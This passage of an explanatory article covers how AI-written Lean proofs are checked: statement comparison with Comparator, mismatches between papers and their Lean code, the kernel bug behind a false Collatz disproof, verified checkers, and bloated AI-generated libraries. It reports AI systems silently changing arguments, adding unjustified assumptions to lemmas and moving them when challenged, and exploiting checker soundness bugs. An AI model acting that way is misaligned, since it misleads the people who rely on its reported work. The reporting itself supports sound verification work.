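theorem even_plus_even {a b : Nat} (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := sorry
```

Whoever claims to have a proof supplies a solution file. Suppose it looks like this:

```lean
def IsEven (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ b, a ≤ 2 * b

theorem even_plus_even {a b : Nat} (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
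```

This compiles, uses no `sorry`, and states the theorem in exactly the same words as the challenge, but it relies on the faulty definition of `IsEven` from earlier, with ≤ in place of =. According to the tool's documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, the program works through these steps:

1. It builds the challenge file in a sandbox and exports the result to a plain data format.
2. It does the same with the solution file.
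3. It compares the two versions of the theorem, along with every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly. The false solution fails here because the two definitions of `IsEven` differ.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the user has allowed.
5. It runs the exported solution through Lean's kernel again, and through the separately written checker nanoda if the user has asked for that.

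Comparator's guarantee holds only if the user hasn't already compiled the solution outside the sandbox, since the solution's code could secretly rewrite the challenge file. The guarantee also depends on the checkers. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that a malicious proof could exploit even through comparator.

With Comparator, people still have to answer Buzzard's first question, but they need to read only the challenge file and whatever it imports. If the file imports only mathlib and its theorem is already in mathlib, they have almost nothing to read.

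Someone still has to write a challenge that states the right result. The Lean statement in the Lech paper, which is in a folder of comparator challenges in OpenAI's repository, is of Corollary 5.4. A correct proof would pass and establish with certainty that the corollary holds, but Lech's conjecture would be no closer to being checked.

Challenges that leave part of the answer open are easier to game. Suppose a user wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and asks for a statement equivalent to it, expecting either "true" or "false". A solution can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, prove the equivalence in one step, and be accepted by comparator. The documentation therefore requires another verifier, possibly a person, to inspect every solution to such a challenge.

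### When the statement itself is long

A challenge file can also be too long to read comfortably. The Hodge conjecture is a well-known open problem about the shapes of certain spaces defined by polynomial equations. In November 2026 somebody proposed a formal statement of it for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean. The statement alone needed more than 10,000 lines on top of mathlib, because mathlib doesn't yet have some of the necessary definitions.

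The AI company Axiom faced a similar problem with a theorem it had proved in Lean, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists all of them, in several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. Axiom's statement is part of Tau Ceti, a Lean library written by AI, and the file that contains it imports more than 250,000 lines of that library. Only about 5,600 of these lines hold definitions that affect the theorem's meaning, including the definitions of most of the sporadic groups. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He wrote that the existence of Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

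A successful proof is strong evidence that no group is missing from the list. For example, the statement that every prime number below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or 7 becomes false if someone types 8 instead of 7, because 7 is a prime and isn't on the list, so no proof can exist. Similarly, if Axiom's system had defined one of the sporadic groups incorrectly, the real group would almost certainly be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, since mathematicians are confident that the true classification is correct.

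But if someone adds 9 to the list of primes, the statement is still true and has a proof. A list of groups could also contain extra entries, or define one of the infinite families too broadly. A definition that accidentally covered every group would make the theorem trivial. Two sporadic groups could also have their names swapped. The list would still be complete, but later work that cited either one by name would be about the wrong group.

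Separate theorems can catch most of these errors. Someone could prove that every group on the list is simple, and that each sporadic group has the known number of elements. The Liquid Tensor team's folder of examples served the same purpose. These checks would take far less human effort than reading 5,600 lines.

A proof is weaker evidence that the formal statement matches the claim when the result is new. Nobody knew in advance that OpenAI's theorems were true, so a proof could mean that the claim is right or that the formal statement is easier to prove than the claim. Tao warned in February 2026 that a subtle error in a formal statement can let someone prove it on a technicality, and that the risk is greatest when AI wrote the statement too. A long proof that uses the expected tools is somewhat reassuring, because a statement that is true only because of such an error usually has a short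 proof.

### A correct theorem and an unchecked paper

Even if the main statement is right, Lean may not have checked the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, illustrate this with a claim about a cubic polynomial:

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } x \ge -1.$$

They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of it and asked for a Lean version. The bad proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are at least 0. Both steps are wrong. Multiplying out the brackets gives x³ + x² − x − 1, which is a different polynomial, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The model found the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², where both factors really are at least 0. A Lean proof along these lines is:

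```lean
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x + 1) * (x - 1)^2 := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (by linarith) (sq_nonneg _)
```

Lean accepts the formal proof, so the theorem is true. But someone told only that "the proof has been formalized" would wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound. An AI system that stops as soon as Lean accepts its code has no reason to reproduce a mistake in the original argument, or to follow a correct argument if it finds an easier one.

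Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in a much more important proof, which OpenAI published in September 2026. The proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and shows that a smooth flow under a smooth outside force can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues object that some of the paper's lemmas differ from the ones in the Lean code. They don't claim that the paper contains an error, and they don't dispute that the theorem has been formalized, as Hales lists it.

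One of these lemmas, 8.6, is about an operation N that differentiates a function in a fixed direction, and its inverse N⁻¹. The functions live on a torus, a square whose opposite sides are joined. Write ‖F‖ with a subscript m for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m takes. The paper and the Lean code then give different bounds:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{m+4} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{m+5}$$

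The Lean version is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative of F.

The difference comes from how each argument sums an infinite series. Any smooth function F on the torus is a sum of waves, one for each pair k of integers, and |k| measures how fast the wave oscillates.

- If F has s bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻ˢ.
- Applying N⁻¹ multiplies this by at most a constant times 1 + |k|.
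- Differentiating m times multiplies it by at most a constant times (1 + |k|)ᵐ.

Together, the contribution from k is at most a constant times

$$(1+|k|)^{\,m+1-s}.$$

In two dimensions, the sum over all k is finite if the exponent is below −2. The paper takes s = m + 4, which gives an exponent of −3. The Lean proof takes s = m + 5 because it reuses a general lemma that needs an exponent of −4.

Both sums are finite, so the paper's stronger bound appears to be correct. The main theorem doesn't need it, since the functions in the lemma have derivatives of every order and Lean has checked the complete argument with the weaker bound. A reader has to do the calculation to find out that this mismatch is harmless.

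The second mismatch is more substantial and concerns a bound in the proof. To show that two solutions of the equations are the same, the paper bounds a term involving the difference in their pressures, using a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operation, but its bound includes an extra quantity that measures how quickly the difference in velocities changes from place to place. Neither bound obviously implies the other.

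Later work can still safely build on the main theorem and on the lemmas as stated in the Lean code. But the paper's version of Lemma 8.6, with its four derivatives, rests on an ordinary written argument. The formal proofs of the Kepler conjecture and the liquid tensor theorem also differed from the originals, but those teams explained their changes, whereas an AI system may change an argument without reporting it.

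In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority, and that he doesn't know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Most mathematicians don't apply such a strict standard to the results they cite. But it is the right standard for someone reading a paper to learn from its proof, and a Lean certificate for a different argument is little help to that reader.

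### Why no program can translate everything faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that perfect translation from ordinary mathematics into Lean is impossible in general. Their argument starts with a polynomial equation that involves a number n and some unknowns. Let n₀ be the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n₀ + 1). If no such n exists, n₀ and r are undefined. Suppose a textbook then includes the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

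The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n₀ exists. If the equation is x + y = n, there is always a solution, x = n and y = 0. So n₀ doesn't exist and neither does r. A simplified version of their Lean translation still compiles:

```lean
noncomputable def n₀ : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n₀ + 1)
theorem square : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
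```

The function `sInf` returns the smallest number in a set, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n₀ to be 0 and r to be 1, and proves that 4 = 4. Like Lean's rule that 2 − 3 is 0, this convention is convenient but can hide a mistake from people who don't know about it.

A faithful translator would have to notice that r is undefined and refuse. Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can always do so once the equations have nine or more unknowns. They start from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed that no program can answer it in every case. Deciding whether n₀ exists is even harder. With a magic box that solved the halting problem, one could check any particular n by writing a program that stops when it finds a solution, then using the box to find out whether it will stop. But there are infinitely many n to check,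 and if every one of them has a solution, the search for n₀ goes on forever.

To show that no cleverer method exists, Bastounis and colleagues use a theorem that turns each computer program into a polynomial equation. The equation is solvable for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. So n₀ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input, and logicians already knew that no method can decide this in general, even with the magic box. More complicated definitions make the problem harder still, with no upper limit.

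The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on OpenAI's papers. It applies to a translator that must give a right answer for every possible definition, including those designed to be as difficult as possible. It does not apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", or to one that requires a proof that n₀ exists before using it, as a careful referee would. People can't solve the problem in general either, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer human translators. It also has nothing to do with mismatches like four derivatives against five, where both statements make sense and a reader only has to compare them. The worked examples are better evidence that AI translation goes wrong in practice.

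### Catching a wrong statement

One remedy is to have someone other than the prover write the statement, preferably before a proof exists, so that the prover can't shift to an easier version. Mathlib contains statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis that its maintainers have checked, and Formal Conjectures does something similar for a wider range of open problems. Such statements can also be wrong, and the collection's Reservoir page invites people to report and fix faulty ones. For a theorem that isn't stated in mathlib, the Lean prover community's guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim, but there may not be enough experts to check hundreds of new papers at once.

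AI systems can do some of the comparing. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had one AI agent compare selected statements from the literature with their counterparts in Anthropic's Lean code, and a second challenge its findings. The agents found many differences in scope and definitions, but none that established a mathematical error. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two Navier–Stokes lemmas, and it described each mismatch in just over three minutes. They had told the model which lemma they suspected, which made the task easier.

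Meta announced 45,000 verified declarations from its project to autoformalize 26 textbooks, but it relied mainly on other AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who read some of the output. Meta reported that it had formalized 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find a single one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0 percent. Brian Nugent found that the results the system had proved from the algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in mathlib. These comments are about individual books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole project, but they concern statements that had passed both Lean and an AI review.

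The AI reviews that worked looked for differences between the paper and the Lean code. A person can check a reported difference, such as four derivatives in the paper and five in the code, within minutes by opening both. Confirming a reported match requires repeating the whole comparison. Until somebody measures how often models miss a mismatch, a reported match can't replace a human reader's check of a theorem that other work will depend on.

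## The false Collatz disproof: errors in the proof checker itself

Reading a statement carefully is no protection if Lean accepts a false proof of it. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and the separately written checker nanoda accepted it.

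Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in Lean's kernel and reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same method could prove or disprove any statement. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), and released it the same day. Lutra Security's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-72844*, lists every version of Lean before the fix as affected.

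This was a soundness bug, an error that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false. It is more dangerous than a `sorry` for people who build on earlier results. Gopinathan's proof of `False` used no axioms, so `#print axioms` would have shown nothing unusual for a theorem that relied on it. A project could have picked up a false lemma just by importing another library.

### An argument that escaped type checking

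The bug was in the kernel's treatment of inductive types, which an author defines by listing the ways to build their values. For example, a tree is a node with a list of smaller trees attached to it:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node (children : List Tree)
```

This definition is nested, because `Tree` appears inside another type, `List Tree`. The kernel deals with nesting by making a special copy of `List` that can hold only trees. The result is roughly this pair of definitions, which refer to each other directly:

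```lean
mutual
  inductive Tree where
    | node (children : TreeList)
  inductive TreeList where
    | nil
    | cons (first : Tree) (rest : TreeList)
end
```

`List` takes one argument, the type of its entries. Some types also take arguments that their values never use, called phantom parameters. For example, a programmer might define a type of lengths that takes a unit as an argument, so that Lean rejects adding meters to feet even though each length is just a number. When the kernel made its copy of a type with a phantom parameter, it left the parameter out. The kernel type checked only the copy, so nothing checked the omitted argument.

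An author could therefore put a nonsensical expression there and make the kernel treat one type as another. Since Lean checks a proof by its type, this can make it accept an ordinary value as a "proof" of `False`. After the fix, the kernel checks these arguments too.

Ordinary Lean code would not have triggered the bug, because Lean's front end, which translates users' code for the kernel, checks the arguments and catches the error. Kumar's proof avoided the front end through metaprogramming, in which Lean code builds a definition and sends it straight to the kernel. Someone suggested restricting metaprogramming to block such attacks. De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

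Anyone who doubts an older theorem can recheck its proof with a repaired kernel. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers, the official kernel from version 4.35.0, which includes the fix, accepts all of mathlib in about 34 minutes of processor time. By contrast, if a journal learns that a referee was careless, someone has to reread every paper they approved.

### Two bugs in two programs

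Nanoda, an external checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different language, Rust, didn't have the kernel's bug, so it checked the argument that the official kernel skipped. But it had an unrelated bug in its treatment of projections, expressions that pick out one part of a structure, such as the first half of a pair. A projection names the type of structure it applies to, and nanoda didn't verify that name. As a result, it wrongly accepted the skipped argument in Kumar's proof.

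Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and its fix came a week before Gopinathan's report, but the Collatz proof had passed a week-old version of nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, suggested that AI models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

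Other discoveries fit Breitner's explanation. Earlier in 2026, people had used Claude to find bugs in Rocq. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that on July 22 Lean's developers fixed another soundness bug in the kernel, which Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike the Collatz bug, it couldn't get past comparator, because it worked only if the malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel. In a comment quoted by Openwall (2026), de Moura predicted more such discoveries: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

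Whether an AI system would cheat this way without being told to is a separate question. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

Lean4lean, another external checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author, Mario Carneiro, had carried over the kernel's method for inductive types. A second checker gives no extra protection against errors in the parts it copies from the first.

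### Paulson's objection and the bug hunt

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that external checkers are worthwhile. His *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), published two days after Gopinathan's report, says he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Such checks require Lean to store complete proofs, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare doesn't work either.

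Soon afterwards, however, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, which found more programming mistakes. De Moura lists six fixes and reports that nanoda caught every one of these bugs. Like the Collatz bug, they were reachable only through metaprogramming.

This doesn't quite contradict Paulson, since people found the bugs by looking for them, and no false theorem was circulating for nanoda to catch. But an attacker who relied on any one of those bugs would have failed against nanoda. The Collatz proof needed two different bugs at once, one of which had already been fixed. External checkers seem to make an attack considerably harder, as long as people keep them up to date.

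Paulson also thinks Lean's kernel does too much. In systems such as HOL Light and Isabelle, the kernel has only a few basic rules, and everything else, including inductive types and recursive functions, has to be derived from them outside the kernel. The derivations are tedious, but a mistake in one can't produce a contradiction. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel, which is where the Collatz bug was. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, though he notes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

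Lean's developers have moved some way toward his position. They are simplifying the kernel's logic, and in August Breitner announced a tool that constructs any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones, along with proofs that the construction obeys the expected rules.

### A checker with a proof

Another way to deal with bugs in checkers is to prove that a checker has none. Carneiro had been working on such a proof for lean4lean for years, but in the summer of 2026 it didn't yet cover inductive types. De Moura thinks finishing that part would have exposed the Collatz bug.

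Breitner didn't want to wait. On July 30 he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step in set theory. The idea was to translate each Lean expression $e$ into a set $[e]$ and to keep two promises:

- When the checker finds that $e$ has type $t$, it also proves that $[e] \in [t]$.
- When it simplifies $e$ to $e'$, it also proves that $[e] = [e']$.

After a few weeks the program could handle a sizable part of mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it.

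His next checker, con-leche, comes with a general proof that covers every input, so it doesn't have to justify each step as it runs. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model every type is a set, and every value of the type is a member of the set. `False` becomes the empty set:

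$$[\texttt{False}] = \varnothing.$$

If con-leche accepted a proof $p$ of `False`, then $[p]$ would be a member of the empty set, which has no members. Con-leche therefore can't accept any proof of `False`.

The guarantee doesn't make con-leche slower than the official kernel. On mathlib, it executes about 31% fewer instructions than that kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads. In the Lean Kernel Arena's late-November round, con-leche gave no wrong answers on 247 tests but declined nine of them, mostly valid proofs that use features it doesn't support. Several of the other 35 checkers in the arena still accept at least one invalid proof.

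### What the proof assumes

Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency.

Lean's logic is usually compared with standard set theory plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the ordinary operations on sets. Logicians already knew that this extended theory is consistent if and only if Lean's logic is. But a consistent system can still prove false statements about numbers. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove the stronger result that a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers is provable in Lean's logic exactly when it is provable in the extended set theory. The Collatz conjecture is such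 a statement, so if there were a genuine disproof in Lean, there would also be one in the extended set theory.

Trusting con-leche also means trusting the official Lean kernel, which checked con-leche's proof. Con-leche was supposed to guard against errors in that kernel, but a kernel bug affects only proofs that use it. The apparent circularity would therefore undermine con-leche's guarantee only if a bug had let a mistake through in this one proof. That is unlikely to happen by accident, because ordinary Lean code could not trigger the known bugs.

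People also don't have to rely on the official kernel here. The arena includes con-leche's own code among its tests, and 27 of the 36 checkers accept it, including nanoda. A hidden flaw would have to get past all 27. Because of con-leche's theorem, a reader who later uses the program to check proofs only needs the kernel to have been right about that theorem, not about each new proof. Somebody still has to read the theorem's statement and confirm that it expresses consistency.

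The proof covers con-leche's algorithm, but not the compiler that turns the program into machine code or the runtime, the supporting software that handles things like memory and very large numbers. Errors at that level are a real risk. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug in the low-level function that Lean uses to cut up strings of text. The security firm used the bug to make Lean display blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although the kernel's logic was not at fault.

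To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The translation, con-ron, has a proof that it follows con-leche's algorithm. Rust has its own compiler and runtime, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both languages have the same bug in the same place. If con-leche and con-ron both accept a proof, it is therefore very unlikely that they did so because of a compiler bug.

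Since version 4.35.0, Lean users can run these checks with one command, `lake check`. It exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox with a stripped-down copy of the official kernel. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, as well as a version of the official kernel that stops if something corrupts its memory. The normal version might give a wrong answer in that case.

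### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

Con-leche had its first big test within weeks, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of it, which is that if zeta is zero at a complex number s other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement also excludes s = 1, where zeta is undefined in ordinary mathematics but has a value in Lean by convention.

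Volunteers set out to answer Buzzard's four questions about Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published results as they came in:

| Time on November 20 (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | all 175,187 files compile without errors |
| about 18:17 | the official kernel accepts every file a second time |
| 19:05 | nanoda accepts the exported proof, after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
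| 21:19 | con-leche accepts the exported proof, after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| about 21:55 | lean4lean accepts every file |

The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Two tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that it proves mathlib's statement.

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 declined to check the proof because it contains a kind of inductive type that they didn't support. A newer version of con-leche did support it. A verified checker should decline in such cases, because its guarantee extends only to the features that its own correctness proof covers.

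The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. By then, con-ron and several checkers from outside contributors had also accepted the proof. The document gives con-leche and con-ron a special role because their consistency proofs also answer the worry that Lean's logic has a flaw that a proof could exploit.

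The checkers worked on an export of the proof, which is plain data and can't run malicious code. The export also made checking easier for outsiders. Buzzard had borrowed a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory to compile the 13-million-line Fermat proof, but anyone who downloads the Riemann export can skip compilation and run con-leche in about 50 gigabytes. They don't have to trust whoever made the file, because if it contains a valid proof of mathlib's statement, the theorem is true wherever the file came from. Dozens of people also compiled the library themselves and got an identical export.

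The unpacked export takes up 61.6 gigabytes, the kind of burden Paulson objects to. But people could run the proof through so many unrelated programs within a day only because it had been stored.

### Developments of 50 million lines

In October, before the Riemann proof appeared, de Moura warned that current external checkers won't be able to handle the largest projects. A repository for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, a result in information theory, has more than 50 million lines, about four times as many as the Fermat proof. Some members of the Lean community are proposing libraries of over a billion lines.

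The Riemann check shows that a large machine can handle 17 million lines. Its export was about 3,600 bytes per line of code. At that rate, 50 million lines would need about 180 gigabytes and a billion lines about 3.6 terabytes, and a checker's memory use would probably grow too. Some checkers are also slow. The official kernel, which uses only one thread, was still checking the Riemann export at 22:05 UTC on November 20, long after nanoda had finished.

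De Moura names two remedies that the Lean FRO is working on. A binary export format would replace the present text files and take up less space. Incremental checking would let an external checker reuse its earlier work. The checker now starts again from the axioms each time, even if the author has changed only one lemma. This hardly matters for a finished theorem, which needs only a few successful checks, but it matters much more for a library that changes every day, such as the AI-written Tau Ceti, which had passed 3 million lines by October.

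## Tau Ceti: machine-written proofs that are correct but hard to maintain

Faster checkers will help with libraries of many millions of lines, but somebody also has to keep the code working and usable. In *sloplib*, posted to the Lean community's chat on February 4, 2026, Kevin Buzzard (2026) imagined a copy of mathlib to which AI adds whatever it can prove. The proofs might be ten times as long as an expert's and include pointless definitions, but none would contain a `sorry`. AI would repair the library after every update, and someone would pay for it. Buzzard asked how, if at all, such a library would collapse.

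Buzzard asked because AI can't work in Lean on a problem until Lean has the definitions needed to state it. He guessed that about 1,000 more definitions would be enough to state the big new theorems in every area, and that AI might write them in months, while mathlib's contributors would need years.

### The predicted failures

Some of the answers were about computing. Anne Baanen pointed out that mathlib already needs ten build machines and that AI-written files would be huge. Buzzard himself had often seen AI raise Lean's limit on the computation allowed for one proof to 500 times the default. Bryan Wang worried that the library would outgrow an ordinary mathematician's computer.

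Shreyas Srinivas expected many slightly different definitions of the same concept, leaving users to spend their time working out which ones to avoid. Rémy Degenne wondered whether AI could build on such definitions at all. It does well with mathlib's objects because people have written a carefully chosen set of lemmas for each one. Srinivas had recently asked GPT-5.2 to formalize a famous theorem about computers that try to reach agreement. The early definitions went smoothly, but the model later added unjustified assumptions to key lemmas, and moved them elsewhere when Srinivas objected.

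Chris Birkbeck thought that nobody would bother to write a mathlib-quality version of a result once a rough one existed, because they would get little credit for it. Filippo Nuccio feared losing the shared knowledge of how to formalize mathematics well, which contributors learn by meeting mathlib's high standards.

A library that grew faster than mathlib could become the main source from which later models learn Lean. Alex Meiburg expected careless definitions in such a library to multiply, because models trained on them tend to write more. Michal Buran replied that AI companies can filter their training data.

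Buzzard found the point about definitions the most convincing. The Langlands program, a large area of number theory, needs objects called connected reductive groups. Anyone defining them in Lean must first choose between two quite different representations, and a poor choice makes all the later work harder. Buzzard recalled that two earlier definitions had each taken three attempts to get right. When he asked Claude to define connected reductive groups, its definition left out the hardest condition.

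Degenne's doubt has since become much less convincing, because the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem that August reliably built on one another's lemmas.

### Ten to the power n

Joseph Myers thought that Buzzard's "ten times as long" understated the problem, because the bloat would multiply. Suppose an expert can develop a small theory with 20 lemmas, each with a five-line proof. That makes 100 lines. Myers described three levels at which AI might do worse:

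1. Each proof is ten times as long, which gives 1,000 lines.
2. There are ten times as many lemmas and definitions as necessary, which gives 10,000 lines.
3. Nobody has found the right general version, so the library contains ten variants of the whole theory, which gives 100,000 lines.

With $n$ such levels, the code is $10^n$ times as long as it should be. This was a guess, but another participant had seen something similar. Markus de Medeiros works on Iris-Lean, which moves a tool for reasoning about programs from Rocq to Lean. The parts people wrote were about as complex as the originals, but one contributor's AI-written version was about ten times as long. Its early stages looked tolerable, but the later ones, which depended on them, were full of enormous proofs.

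### Sphere packing in eight dimensions

A better-documented case is the sphere packing proof that Math, Inc. completed that same month. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that no arrangement of equal balls in eight-dimensional space is denser than the E₈ packing, which fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25 percent. Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan began to formalize the proof in March 2024. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that they wanted a proof that other people could read, maintain and reuse. The team had written the definitions, the main statement, a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean when Math, Inc.'s agent Gauss filled in the rest in five days.

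The proof uses a theorem by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. Take a smooth function $f$ on $d$-dimensional space that shrinks quickly far from the origin and is never positive at a distance of 1 or more. Suppose also that its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes $f$ as a mixture of waves, is never negative. Then no packing can fill a larger fraction of space than

$$\frac{f(0)}{\hat f(0)} \cdot \text{(volume of a ball of radius } \tfrac12).$$

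Viazovska found a function for which this bound is exactly π⁴/384. The function combines two pieces, $a$ and $b$, and one step of the proof shows that $\hat a = a$ and $\hat b = -b$. Both pieces are integrals along paths in the complex plane, and this step shifts the paths without changing the integrals. The team had proved that such shifts are valid for rectangular paths, but the step requires a path that touches a line where the functions are undefined.

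Gauss proved the result only for the paths that this argument uses. That was enough for the theorem, but an author with a different path would need a new proof, so Hariharan and colleagues want to replace it with something more general. They also found proofs hundreds of lines long, many small definitions with few or no lemmas about them, separate proofs of special cases of theorems already in mathlib, and a proof that 4 = 2 + 2. Gauss did prove a general theorem about modular forms that sphere packing doesn't strictly need.

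Gauss expanded the project from 20,000 lines to 80,000. A clean-up then cut the total to 60,000, and Hariharan and colleagues report that this was harder than generating the proof. If Gauss's additions had been ten times too long, a perfect clean-up would have reduced them from 60,000 lines to 6,000, leaving 26,000 in the whole project. Either the additions were much less bloated than that, or the clean-up removed only the easy part. The second explanation is at least partly right, because the team later discarded the AI's code and started again.

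Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional case in two weeks, working from the original paper. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), this brought the total for both dimensions from 70,000 lines to about 200,000. The code grew less than threefold with the addition of a second major theorem, so there is no sign of tenfold compounding here. Without an expert's version to compare, however, we can't tell how much of the code is unnecessary.

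### Why definitions are harder to repair than proofs

In the spring of 2026, Vasily Ilin and Brian Nugent tested how far AI can improve its own code when an expert explains what is wrong with it. They wrote a Lean statement of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry, using only mathlib's definitions. Claude Code then formalized a textbook proof in about 5,000 lines over nine working days. One of the two researchers, an expert in Lean and mathlib, spent a week reviewing the code as if it were a contribution to a library. Claude and Codex spent two weeks working through the complaints, and the same expert reviewed the code again.

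*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) reports that the agent made 62 definitions of its own in the first version, and only one was done properly. One of the others saved one character of typing. Another gave a new name to the inequality "n is less than the dimension of X". Lean's tactics work on the form of a goal, so a tactic that can handle n < d may fail when the same inequality is hidden behind a name. A third duplicated a mathlib definition under a name that mentioned three unrelated things. Even after someone proves that two such definitions agree, Lean may not apply facts attached to one to the other, which causes some of its most confusing errors.

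The agents fixed nearly everything that the reviewer described precisely. They renamed files, removed needless assumptions, and replaced results of the form "if x = 0 then y = 0" with the more useful "x = y". They rarely found further improvements like these on their own. When the reviewer asked for a general set of lemmas about cohomology, the agents produced a file of nearly 800 lines and added a lemma whenever a later proof needed one, but the definitions didn't noticeably improve.

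Ilin and Nugent's explanation is that there is a clear test of whether a rename or a generalization succeeded, but a good definition has to suit work that nobody has written yet. The evidence comes from one theorem and one reviewer, and the models are now more than half a year old. But the sphere packing work had the same weakness, and a bad definition is hard to replace. According to *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026), an AI system that corrects a definition late has to change every statement and proof that depends on it, and often leaves the library worse by adding conversions between the old and new versions.

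### How Tau Ceti works

Tau Ceti is an attempt to build the kind of library Buzzard described without the predicted failures. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative support it. AI writes all of the mathematics, and people decide what it should write and what counts as good. A contribution goes through these steps:

1. People write a roadmap for an area, such as partial differential equations or reductive algebraic groups, and other people review it.
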